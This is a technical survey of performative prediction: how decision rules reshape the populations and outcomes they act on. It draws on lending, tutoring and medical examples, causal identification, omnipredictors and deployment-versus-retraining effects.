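At the level of the decision rule, people react to who would get which decision, but not to the scores behind it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) works at this level for yes-or-no classifiers. Its map takes a classifier and the original population as inputs, with no parameters. Rules can also be random. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), a value of 0.4 means that a person with the given features has a 40% chance of a positive decision. D(π) leaves out any reaction to the score itself, such as when a borrower gets the loan but loses confidence on seeing a low rating.

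An even narrower form, P(y | x, a), gives the chance of each outcome for a person with features x who receives decision a. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the person's features and that other people's decisions don't affect the outcome. Outcome performativity has the same form but with the prediction ŷ in place of the decision, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = g(x, ŷ, noise). Moving a cutoff can change g without changing P(y | x, a). In Wisconsin, a student with a score of 0.76 was normally labeled moderate risk. If the state had raised the cutoff below which students were labeled high risk from about 0.755 to 0.80, a student with the same score would have had priority for help. So g would have changed even if the help worked as before, while P(y | x, a) would have stayed the same as long as it didn't matter to students why they were getting help. Estimating P(y |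 x, a) from past records is a problem of causal inference.

People may also know only a summary of what a system does. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite the suggestion that people who aren't data scientists respond to a few simple statistics of a model's behaviour. If the only such statistic is the acceptance rate, a lottery and an entrance exam that both admit 30% of applicants have the same effect. Mofakhami and colleagues combine the rate with individual rejections. They devised the simulation, mentioned earlier, in which refused applicants copy randomly chosen people. If p(z) is the original share of people of type z, g(z) their chance of rejection and C the overall rejection rate, the new share is

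p(z)(1 − g(z) + C).

If the lender rejects 40% of applicants overall, a type that it always accepts grows to 1.4 times its former share, and a type that it always rejects shrinks to 0.4 times its former share.

### Two models with one effect, one model with two

If people react only to decisions, quite different scoring models can lead to the same population. Suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a score s, and the lender approves scores of 0.50 or more. A second model gives the score s², and the cutoff is 0.25. The two scores differ by as much as 0.25, but s is at least 0.50 exactly when s² is at least 0.25. Both systems therefore approve the same features, and any change of features that gets an applicant a loan under one also does so under the other. Applicants have the same reasons to change their features, so the resulting population is the same.

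The two systems must agree about everyone who might apply, including people with features that nobody has yet. Suppose no current applicant has ten credit lines, and one system would approve such a person while the other would not. The two systems make the same decisions today, but if credit lines are easy to open, the first will soon attract many applicants with ten of them.

The founding paper's credit simulation violates this principle. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, each applicant changes the alterable features from x to x − εθ, where θ contains the weights the model uses to predict default. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above one half. Doubling every weight, including the intercept, makes the predictions more extreme without changing any decision, but the simulated applicants change their features by twice as much.

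One scoring model can also lead to two different populations, depending on the cutoff. If the lender's cutoff is 0.50, applicants just below 0.50 raise their scores. If it is 0.60, those applicants stay where they are and applicants between 0.50 and 0.60 raise their scores instead, even though the model's parameters are the same. A distribution map must give one population for each input, so D(θ) is undefined without a fixed rule for turning scores into decisions. If h is that rule, then π(x) = h(f(x)), and D(θ) is shorthand for D(π) with h held constant.

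Perdomo and colleagues leave h implicit. They describe D(θ) as the distribution that results from "making decisions according to the model specified by θ". This works while h stays fixed. But a bank that is short of funds may raise its cutoff without changing its model, and its applicants will react even though θ is the same. D(θ) is therefore the most general form only if θ includes the cutoff.

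### Stable and optimal decision rules

Institutions that make decisions usually care more about results than about prediction error. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo define performative optimality directly for a decision rule and note that a loss function can reward good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. Let u(a, y) be the institution's utility when it takes decision a and outcome y follows. For the lender, a repaid loan is worth 1, a default −1 and a refusal 0.

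When decisions affect outcomes, each person has one potential outcome for each decision, written y(a). Let D(φ) be the population under a rule φ, described by people's features together with all their potential outcomes. The average utility of another rule π on that population is

U(π, D(φ)) = the average over D(φ) of u(a, y(a)), where a is the decision under π.

A rule π is performatively stable if no available rule has higher average utility than π on D(π). It is performatively optimal if no available rule π′ has U(π′, D(π′)) greater than U(π, D(π)). The lender's cutoff of 0.60 is both stable and optimal.

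The definition uses potential outcomes because recorded outcomes can make a good rule look unstable. Suppose a group of students graduate with probability 0.70 without tutoring and 0.80 with it, a graduation is worth 1, and a tutoring place costs 0.05. Tutoring everyone is worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 per student, compared with 0.70 for tutoring nobody. A school that tutors everyone records a graduation rate of 0.80. If it treats that rate as fixed when comparing rules, dropping tutoring seems to raise the value to 0.80. Once it drops tutoring, the graduation rate falls to 0.70, and on the new records tutoring seems to lower the value to 0.65. The school would therefore settle on the worse rule. With potential outcomes, tutoring everyone is stable and optimal.

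Steering also has different effects when a rule is judged by utility instead of squared error. A rule can score well on squared error by making bad outcomes predictable, but if a school judges a rule by how many students graduate, the rule scores better only when more of them do. If the utility is a lender's profit, steering may still harm borrowers.

### What a small change in the cutoff does

Perdomo and colleagues justify the sensitivity bound in their retraining theorem by arguing that decisions based on similar models should lead to similar populations. But similar models can lead to opposite decisions about people near a cutoff. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.51 changes only 1% of decisions, but each of those changes from approval to refusal.

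A decision-level version of sensitivity counts the changed decisions. Let Δ(π, π′) be the average of |π(x) − π′(x)| over the population before anyone reacts. If neither rule is random, this is the share of people who get different decisions. Suppose that people react only to their own decisions, and that a different decision changes a person's data by at most κ. Then

W₁(D(π), D(π′)) ≤ κ · Δ(π, π′).

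This holds because moving only the people whose decisions differ turns the first population into the second, and the earth mover's distance W₁ is at most the average distance this requires. With evenly spread scores and two cutoffs c and c′, the bound is κ|c − c′|. The population then changes gradually with the cutoff, even though some individuals change abruptly.

The bound is much weaker when many people have nearly the same score, which happens when applicants are strategic. Under a cutoff of 0.50, 10% of the lender's applicants show a score of exactly 0.50, and another 1% show scores between 0.50 and 0.51. If the lender raises the cutoff to 0.51, it refuses these 11% of applicants until they adjust.

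The jump remains even when the distance between models is measured by their predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues avoid it in their simulation by letting the probability of rejection vary gradually with the score. Suppose instead that the lender rejects everyone below 0.50, that scores are evenly spread, and that rejected applicants again take on the features of randomly drawn people. Lowering every score by 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.0001 in average squared difference but changes the population by about 0.0067 in χ² divergence, so the sensitivity ε must be at least 67. Lowering every score by 0.001 requires an ε of at least 667. The required ε keeps growing as the change gets smaller, so no finite value is enough.

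A lender could soften the jump by randomising near the cutoff, for example by letting the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. Shifting this band up by 0.01 then changes each applicant's chance by at most 10 percentage points. The average change is still 0.01, but it is spread over 11% of applicants instead of falling entirely on 1%. However, two people with the same score may receive different decisions.

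### When other people's decisions matter

P(y | x, a) and the bound above both assume that what happens to one person doesn't depend on the decisions about anyone else. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this locality, and in causal inference it is called no interference. The assumption is plausible for two patients who take different pills, but less so for drivers, because a driver's travel time depends on where the navigation service sends everyone else.

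Locality also fails when places are limited. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school with a fixed budget may have less help for one student because it is helping another, an effect that Kim and Perdomo's model leaves out. If the rule is "tutor the 50 students with the lowest scores", the school can't decide whether to tutor one student until it knows all the other scores.

Suppose the lender can fund only the top 40% of applicants. With evenly spread scores and no reaction, the cutoff is 0.60. If half of the applicants at every score level raise their scores by 0.1, too many people would clear the old cutoff, so it rises to 0.65. Applicants who didn't change anything and have scores between 0.60 and 0.65 lose funding. They make up 2.5% of all applicants, and an equal number of people with true scores between 0.55 and 0.60 take their places. This result can't be written as a function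 of only a person's own features and the instruction "fund the top 40%", because the cutoff depends on how others react. Predicting where the cutoff settles requires an equilibrium analysis.

D(π) can still represent such effects, since it describes the whole population under a rule rather than each individual. But the institution can no longer measure a decision's effect on a few people and extend the result to everyone. If a school has too few tutors, an experiment that gives tutoring to ten more students may correctly measure the benefit to them but overstate the benefit of tutoring everyone.

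### Populations that remember

Like D(θ), D(π) ignores history, so a lender that has used a cutoff of 0.60 for ten years and one that introduced it last month should see the same applicants. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next population from the current one and the deployed model. Written for a decision rule, it is

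dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; πₜ).

In one example, a fixed share of the population adapts to the latest model in each round while the rest stay as they were. In another, several groups adapt at different speeds because some people learn about a new model later than others.

Slow adaptation can make a good change look bad. Suppose the lender raises its cutoff from 0.55, which earns 0.2475 per applicant, to the optimal 0.60. In each round, half of the applicants who have not yet adapted do so. Applicants who have adapted earn the lender 0.25 on average, and the others earn it the 0.24 predicted from its old data. Average earnings in the first round are 0.245, less than at the old cutoff, so a lender that judged the change then would reverse it. Earnings rise to 0.2475 in the second round and 0.24875 in the third.

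Brown and colleagues define a stable pair of a model and a population, because a stable model alone is not enough in settings with memory. The population must stay the same when the institution keeps using the model, and the model must be the best one for that population. Their sensitivity condition uses a bound ε to limit the effects of both the previous population and the model. If ε is below 1, the population always settles when the institution keeps using one model.

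Retraining needs a stricter limit because the two effects add up. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the current prediction. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the latest outcome, so each change in the prediction is 2ε times the one before. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20% per round and retraining never settles. Without the εd term, they would shrink by 40% per round.

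An institution can also wait for the population to settle before it retrains. Brown and colleagues prove that this works, although their guarantee requires more rounds of deployment than retraining every time. When several groups adapt at different speeds, the two approaches take a similar number of rounds, but waiting requires fitting fewer models. Farina and Perdomo show that their guarantee for random mixtures of models extends to populations that depend on the whole history of deployments.

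### Earlier theories that began with decisions

Economists faced the same question about policy long before machine learning researchers did. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to comparing new policies using equations for household spending and business investment that were estimated from past data. Those equations describe what people chose to do under the old policy. If people plan ahead, a new policy changes their plans, so the equations change too. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

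Suppose, as a simplification, that a household earns 5% interest and spreads any windfall evenly over an indefinite future. It would spend about $4.76 of a one-off $100 government payment in the first year, but the full $100 if it expected the same payment every year. An economist with data only on one-off payments would conclude that households spend about 5% of what they receive, and would underestimate first-year spending under a permanent programme by a factor of 21.

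The first-year decision is a $100 payment in both cases, but the household reacts differently because it also responds to the rule it expects for later payments. The reaction would therefore have to be written as P(y | x, a, π) instead of P(y | x, a), and data collected under one rule may not apply under another. Lucas proposed to model people's aims and constraints, which he expected to stay the same when policy changed, and to derive their behaviour from these.

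Theories of strategic applicants take the same approach when they derive people's behaviour from benefits and costs. This approach helps only if the assumed aims are roughly right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that the standard version, which assumes perfectly rational applicants who all behave alike, predicts sharper jumps than real populations show.

Operations researchers came to decision-dependent populations through stochastic programming, a method for choosing a plan before chance events occur, usually with fixed probabilities. In problems with decision-dependent uncertainty, the plan can affect when the planner learns something or how likely an event is. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) describes a company that chooses when to exploit oil wells. Its choice affects when it learns how much oil it can recover, but not the amount. Similarly,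 a lender learns whether applicants repay only by lending to them.

The second kind is closer to a performative effect. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (2024) writes the probability of an event ξ under a plan x as P[ξ | x], and calculates it as a product of separate probabilities that each depend on the plan. Suppose two power lines fail independently, each with probability 0.10, and reinforcing a line reduces its probability of failure to 0.02. The probability that both lines fail is 0.01 if the planner reinforces neither, 0.002 if the planner reinforces one, and 0.0004 if the planner reinforces both. Research on this kind has lagged behind research on timing, and *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) still describes it as sparse.

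In this literature, "decision" has the broader meaning of the planner's whole plan. For a lender, that would be the rule π, not one applicant's approval, so P[ξ | x] corresponds to D(π). The planner is assumed to know how the probabilities depend on the plan, so it can search for the optimal plan directly. Work on performative prediction usually starts from an unknown map instead and studies where retraining leads.

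When the planner knows only roughly how the distribution depends on its plan, it can guard against the worst case among several possible distributions. Which distributions are possible also depends on the plan. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) studies this approach.

Both fields often simplify the problem by separating chance from the reaction. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* reports that the main strategy has been to transform the problem so that its probabilities no longer depend on the decision. Simulations in performative prediction achieve this separation by adding an assumed response to real records. A lender with a formula for the response could take one sample of applicants and calculate how they would react to every possible cutoff.

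*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) connects the two fields. An agent observes the planner's decision and weighs the benefit of reacting against the penalty for moving away from its usual behaviour. The resulting distribution depends on the decision only through the agent's best response. The solution, like a stable model, is a Nash equilibrium.

### Where a reaction enters the system

D(π) gives the total effect of a rule but doesn't show where that effect comes from. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) split a decision system into parts, with the prediction and the decision rule as separate steps, and ask which part the decision affects. They distinguish five feedback loops, all of which can occur in lending.

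| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People from a group that is often refused stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A loan makes someone more or less creditworthy |
| Feature | The recorded features | A default lowers a borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A higher interest rate leads to a default |
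| Machine learning model | The data for the next model | The lender sees repayment only for loans it made |

The first four loops change the population, so they belong in D(π). The fifth changes which part of the population the lender can learn from, even if nobody reacts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* represents these two effects separately. D(θ) describes how the population reacts to the model's parameters, while the lender observes a person's outcome only if their score reaches a fixed cutoff.

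A sampling loop can change the makeup of a population even if no individual changes. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, 496 from one group and 504 from another that was less interested in a certain item on average. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and a newcomer replaced each one. The chance that the newcomer came from a given group equalled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 users. The size of the decline depends on the assumption that users attract others like themselves.

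Some loops have a strategic version, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial even when no ill will is involved. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule changes their real preparation, which is an individual loop, while coaching that raises only the test score creates a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to tell apart, since many papers describe a change in recorded features as a change in people's qualifications. None of the 27 papers they reviewed described a strategic version of the sampling or outcome loop.

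People can also work together to change the training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group that adds a rare pattern to its members' records and gives those records the label it wants the model to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the data and the pattern occurs in a share ξ of ordinary records, a firm that fits the best possible classifier will assign that label to records with the pattern at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α of the time. If 1% of users take part and the pattern occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary records, the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. Its members react to the firm's retraining, which no single decision rule π describes.

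Different loops can produce similar data. A higher interest rate can raise the default rate through an outcome loop, by making loans harder to repay, or through a sampling loop, by driving safer borrowers away. Lowering an existing borrower's interest rate would prevent a default only in the first case.

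## What can be learned when a decision changes the outcome of the person it is about?

When a lender asks whether a lower interest rate would prevent a default, it is comparing two futures for one borrower. In outcome performativity, the borrower's income and credit history are the same in both futures, and only the outcome can differ. This is simpler than the general case because the same people apply whichever model the lender deploys, so a new model can change only their outcomes.

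Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, describe this case with the equation

Y = g(X, Ŷ, noise).

Here Ŷ = f(X) is the prediction that the deployed model f makes for a person with features X, and Y is that person's outcome. The model can affect Y only through Ŷ.

The lender would like to know the average outcome for people with features x if they receive the prediction ŷ, whatever the current model predicts for them:

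M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The "do" marks a value that somebody sets rather than merely observes. A lender that knew M could test a new model without deploying it, by inserting the model's predictions into M.

An ordinary regression of outcomes on features cannot replace M, because the outcomes in the lender's records already include the effect of the old predictions. Suppose the outcome is a function of the features plus α times the prediction. A model that fits the old records perfectly without using the predictions as an input will be off by α times the change in each person's prediction. If α = 0.5 and every prediction changes by 0.2, each estimate is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the average squared error.

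### When the decision screens off the prediction

In most applications, the prediction Ŷ matters because somebody acts on it. If A is the decision, we can write the outcome as Y = g(X, A, noise) instead when A screens off Ŷ, meaning that Ŷ carries no further information about Y once the features X and the decision A are known.

The prediction must then have no effect of its own. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better because others expect more of them. If a teacher sees a red label and expects less of a student, the label can affect the student even if the school offers no extra help. A school that recorded only who got tutoring would miss this effect.

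The records must also include every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may decide on a treatment partly because a patient looks frail. If the records don't mention frailty, treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features already differed before treatment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, show that the hospital can still separate the effects if it also records the common cause, which here is frailty.

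When screening off holds, the analyst's problem is easier because there may be only two decisions, while a prediction can take any value between 0 and 1. Chance also has to play some part only in the decision, so the prediction can follow a fixed formula.

### Why a system's own records may not reveal its effect

Most deployed models are deterministic, so everyone with the same features gets the same prediction. Suppose the old model predicts ŷ = 0.8x, and the true average outcome is 0.5x + 0.5ŷ. The average outcome in the records for people with feature x is then 0.9x. The formula 0.9x, in which predictions have no effect, fits these records as well as the true formula does. So does 0.1x + ŷ, in which predictions have twice their real effect. If a new model predicts 0 for everyone, the true average becomes 0.5x, while the other two formulas give 0.9x and 0.1x.

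More data of the same kind cannot show which of the three formulas is right, because they all agree about every person in the records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any deterministic model whose predictions affect outcomes, unless the analyst can make further assumptions about g. The data lack what causal inference researchers call overlap, because people with the same features always received the same prediction.

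Adding the old predictions to the training data can increase a model's error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated outcomes for people in a census income data set and fitted a linear model to 200,000 records, with the old predictions as an extra input. The fitted model put all the weight on the prediction and none on the features. Its error was high when they switched to a very different predictor, whether predictions affected outcomes strongly or weakly. A model that left out the predictions had lower error.

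### What can separate the two effects

Randomisation is the most reliable remedy. If tutoring is assigned at random among students with the same features, the difference in their outcomes is the effect of tutoring. In the census simulation, even a little random noise in the old predictions was enough for the fitted model to carry over to the new predictor. With few records, however, estimates that rely on so little noise are very uncertain.

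The records still cover only combinations of features and predictions that could have occurred. A lender that approves applicants at random only when their scores are between 0.45 and 0.55 can learn what a loan does for people in that band, but not for someone who scores 0.20. Randomising more widely is often unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation does not currently allow.

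Predictions sometimes vary by chance even when nobody randomises them. For example, two students of equal ability can get different SAT scores through luck, and therefore different predictions. An analyst who knows how much luck affects the test can use this variation almost like deliberate randomisation.

Decisions with only a few possible values also help, because they jump at a cutoff while most other influences change gradually. A comparison across a cutoff, like the one in Wisconsin, gives the effect only near that cutoff. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect extends to everyone if the outcome is the sum of a smooth function of the features and an effect of the output, but this requires the output to affect everyone equally. In Wisconsin, a high-risk label would have to help a student with a score of 0.30 exactly as much as one with a score of 0.755, which is hard to believe.

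An analyst can sometimes also separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features if the old model is more complex than the features' own effect on the outcome. Suppose the model predicts ŷ = x², and outcomes in the records follow 0.5x + 0.5x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of x is linear, the 0.5x² term must come from the prediction, whose effect is therefore 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this to be useful because modern models are often more complex than the relationships they describe. It is a weaker basis than randomisation, because if the direct effect of x is also curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction.

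These methods all work only if the institution has recorded what its system predicted or decided. Benchmark data sets rarely include this information. Even with good records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model in small steps, because conclusions about a very different model depend more on assumptions.

### Why the lowest prediction error can mean withholding help

Knowing the effect of each decision is not enough to choose between them. Suppose a student graduates with probability 0.1 without help and 0.5 with it. If the true probability is p, the best forecast is p, and its average squared error is p(1 − p).

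| Decision | Chance of graduating | Best forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Help | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A system that minimises squared error will withhold help, because the outcome of a student who will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than that of one with an even chance. The forecasts in both rows are already the best possible, so the fault is in the objective, and better data or a better model would not change the choice. The same objective happens to favour helping a student whose chance of passing would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, because the two errors are then reversed.

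A school could add a penalty of λ for each student who does not graduate. The total loss is then 0.09 + 0.9λ without help and 0.25 + 0.5λ with it, so help is better when λ is above 0.4. A school that cares only about graduation can leave out the forecast error and compare the benefit of help with its cost. If a graduation is worth 1, help is worthwhile for this student at any cost below 0.4.

### One model for many objectives

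A school that changes its mind about λ would normally have to train a new decision rule. Kim and Perdomo, in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, propose learning the outcomes once and choosing the objective later. The school learns p(x, a), the probability that a student with features x graduates under decision a. For any loss ℓ, it then chooses

the a that minimises the average of ℓ(x, a, y), where y = 1 with probability p(x, a).

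For the student above, the model consists of two numbers, 0.1 and 0.5. The school can use them to find the best decision for any cost of help. Someone who wanted as few graduates as possible could use the same two numbers. The model stays valid whichever decision is made, because it contains a separate probability for each one.

The true probabilities may be too complicated to learn, and a simple approximation can be useless. In an example from Kim and Perdomo, a person's type is x = ±1, the decision is a = ±1, and the probability of success is 0.5 + βxa. If β = 0.3, people succeed 80% of the time when the decision matches their type and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the data come from random decisions, neither the type nor the decision predicts success on its own. A logistic regression that treats them as separate influences gives everyone a 50% chance under both decisions, which offers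 no basis for choosing between them.

Their solution, a performative omnipredictor, does not have to be right about every person. It is a model p whose recommended rule, for every loss in a chosen class, does almost as well as the best rule in a benchmark class H. To achieve this, the model only has to estimate certain averages to within ε: the loss of each benchmark rule and the loss of each rule that it recommends itself. If r is the recommended rule for some loss and h is any benchmark rule, then

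true loss of r ≤ estimated loss of r + ε ≤ estimated loss of h + ε ≤ true loss of h + 2ε.

The middle step holds because r is the best possible rule according to the model's own estimates.

The learning algorithm starts with a rough model and looks for a loss and a rule for which the model gets the average loss wrong by more than ε. It corrects that error and repeats. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/ε². The data required grows polynomially with 1/ε and the number of possible decisions, but only with the logarithm of the number of benchmark rules, which doubles when a million rules become a trillion.

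The guarantee makes no assumption about how decisions affect outcomes, so the effect can jump at a cutoff or differ from person to person. Its other assumptions are stricter:

- Outcomes are yes or no, the number of possible decisions is finite, and losses are bounded.
- Features stay fixed, which rules out people who change them to obtain a better decision.
- Each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person.
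- The data come from a randomised trial in which every decision is equally likely for everyone.
- An ordinary learning algorithm can find the best rule in H when nobody reacts.

Kim and Perdomo also extend the guarantee to populations with a different mix of people, as long as each kind of person responds to decisions as before and the designer specifies the possible mixes during training.

The randomised trial is the hardest requirement to meet in practice. A school would have to give help by lottery, even among students who clearly need it or clearly don't. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn an omnipredictor from ordinary records. The guarantee also only compares the recommended rule with the benchmark rules in H, so if all of those are poor, the recommended rule may be poor too.

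### Accurate predictions are always possible

Schools often do the reverse and let a single forecast trigger the decision. Suppose a school helps everyone whose forecast is below 0.3, and all its students are like the one above. If the forecast is 0.1, the school helps them and half graduate, but if it is 0.5, they get no help and a tenth graduate. No single forecast matches the graduation rate it leads to, because that rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 when the forecast reaches 0.3.

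Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always overcome this problem by randomising. The school could give a randomly chosen half of its students a forecast of 0.299 and the rest a forecast of 0.300. Those just below the cutoff get help and 50% of them graduate, while 10% of the others do, so 30% graduate overall, as forecast.

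The proof uses a stricter notion of accuracy than a match between averages. If p is the forecast and y the outcome, then

|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ ε

must hold for every test function c in a chosen collection. With only c = 1, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, which is what Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind in 1954. A test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys requires a match among girls. This property is called multicalibration. A test that varies continuously with p cannot tell the two groups of students apart once their forecasts are close enough together.

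Unlike the fixed-point arguments of the 1950s, Perdomo's proof gives a practical way to find such forecasts. One suitable algorithm handles people one at a time. For each possible forecast p, it adds up its past errors, y minus the forecast, giving more weight to similar people and similar forecasts. The total is positive if forecasts like p have been too low and negative if they have been too high. The algorithm chooses a p at which the total is zero, or chooses 0 or 1 if there is no such p. After n people, the forecaster stops learning and picks one of the n forecasting rules at random for each new person. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so learning from a hundred times as many people reduces it to a tenth.

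The method needs bounded outcomes and fixed features, but it allows outcomes to respond to the forecast in any way, including with sudden jumps. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo also proves that forecasts that pass the right tests are performatively stable under squared error.

Accurate forecasts can still be bad for the people concerned. In the school, the accurate lottery leaves half of the students without help. If the school gave every student a forecast of 0.1, all of them would get help and 50% would graduate instead of 30%. But that forecast would score much worse, with a squared error of 0.41 against 0.21 for the lottery.

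Perdomo shows that accurate forecasts can have the highest possible squared error. In the example, an event happens with a probability 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Randomising between 0.5 and a slightly higher number gives accurate forecasts, but the event then has a probability of about 0.5 and the squared error is about 0.25. Forecasting 0 or 1 reduces the error to 0.01. But if the event is graduation, 1% of students graduate after a forecast of 0 and 99% after a forecast of 1. Both forecasts have the same squared error, so the school needs another objective to choose between them.

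Accuracy among the people a system has already dealt with can also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* studies how well a model will work for an app's new users when existing users react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

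### The effect of deploying a system and the effect of retraining it

The school's forecasts keep failing because it treats the chance of graduating as one number. The chance of graduating without help is 0.1, and it stays 0.1 whatever the school does. Boeken and colleagues argue that many warning systems should predict this kind of baseline risk, meaning the risk if the system were not in use. They also separate two questions that an institution can ask about its average outcome:

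deployment effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

retraining effect = average outcome with the new model − average outcome with the old model

Suppose the school gave no help before it had a forecasting system. Its first model correctly forecasts a graduation rate of 0.1, so the school helps everyone and the rate rises to 0.5. The deployment effect is +0.4. The school then retrains the model on its latest records, in which half of the students graduate. The new model forecasts 0.5, so the school stops helping and the rate falls back to 0.1. The retraining effect is −0.4, even though the new model fitted the latest data perfectly.

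Boeken and colleagues simulated a similar case in which the outcome is harmful, such as a death. Before deployment, about half of the people suffered this outcome. The system then raised an alarm for everyone whose predicted risk was above one half, and the response to the alarm removed the risk completely. The share who suffered the outcome fell to about 1 in 33. A model retrained on these data underestimated the risk, so the alarms stopped and the harm returned. The estimated effect on the outcome rate was −0.47 for deployment and +0.47 for retraining.

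An institution can sometimes estimate these effects before deploying a system. Boeken and colleagues suggest showing a doctor the new prediction and recording which treatment the doctor would choose, while a second doctor who has not seen the prediction treats the patient. If the prediction affects the outcome only through the treatment, the hospital can use existing records to estimate the outcome for each combination of features and treatment, then average those estimates over the treatments that doctors would choose with the new system. The hospital can also use the method in reverse to recover the baseline risk while a system is in use and, under further assumptions, to correct for unobserved outcomes.

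This method also requires overlap, meaning that any treatment doctors would choose under the new system must already appear in the records of similar patients. As Boeken and colleagues describe it, the simulated example does not meet this condition because nobody receives the protective action before deployment. Researchers therefore cannot use data from that period to estimate how well the action works without a further assumption.

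Direct evidence collected after deployment would be better, but it is scarce. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020. Most of the devices' evaluations took place before deployment, and hardly any took place afterwards.

Baseline risk is not always enough to make a good decision either. Boeken and colleagues prove that baseline risk is the right prediction when an action reduces the risk to a known level and the institution wants to act as rarely as possible. Suppose instead that a school has one tutoring place. Tutoring would raise one student's chance of graduating from 0.10 to 0.12, and another's from 0.50 to 0.80. Ranking by baseline risk gives the place to the first student, who would gain far less.

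### A calibrated prediction can lead to a worse decision

A system's effect also depends on what its users infer from its predictions. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that leave out the treatment a patient will receive. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient will live for two months. The doctor may not know how earlier patients were treated. If they had little treatment, a heavy treatment might help, but if they all had the heaviest treatment, it would probably only add to the patient's suffering.

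Nyberg and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly calibrated prediction misleads a perfectly rational doctor. A patient's outcome is a feature x, plus the treatment effect times the amount of treatment, plus noise, and higher outcomes are better. Earlier patients received an average treatment of 1, and the true effect is +1, so the correct prediction for a patient with feature x is x + 1. The doctor must choose a treatment of either 1 or 0. Before seeing a prediction, the doctor expects an effect of about +1 and would choose 1.

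The doctor's only mistake is being certain that the average past treatment was −1, on a scale that allows negative amounts. A patient with x = 1 arrives, and the model predicts an outcome of 2. The doctor reasons that 2 = 1 + effect × (−1), concludes that the effect is −1, and withholds treatment, which lowers the patient's expected outcome from 2 to 1.

Better calibration could not have prevented this mistake. If past treatment had averaged −1 and the effect were −1, the same prediction would be just as well calibrated and the doctor would be right. The doctor needed to know that past treatment in the training data averaged 1. Given that fact, the same prediction implies an effect of +1 and leads to the right decision.

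Nyberg and colleagues also simulated a doctor choosing between two doses of chemotherapy with the help of a model trained on 1,000 earlier patients. When the doctor was wrong only about the effect of treatment, the prediction corrected the mistake and improved outcomes. But when the doctor was wrong about past doses, the prediction sometimes led to worse outcomes than no prediction.

These results show that harm is possible but don't show that it is common. The simulations use linear relationships, artificial data and a single prediction, and the simulated doctor updates beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation, which real doctors don't do. The results still suggest that a hospital should tell doctors how the patients in the training data were treated.

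### Loans that lower a borrower's credit score

The outcome of one decision can also affect the next. A borrower who defaults gets a lower credit score, which makes the next loan harder to obtain. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a single round of this process. If a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), a loan changes the score on average by

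Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ(x) over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The lender from the earlier examples, which gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default, would lend to someone with a 60% chance of repaying and earn 0.2 on average, while the borrower's score would fall by an average of 10 points.

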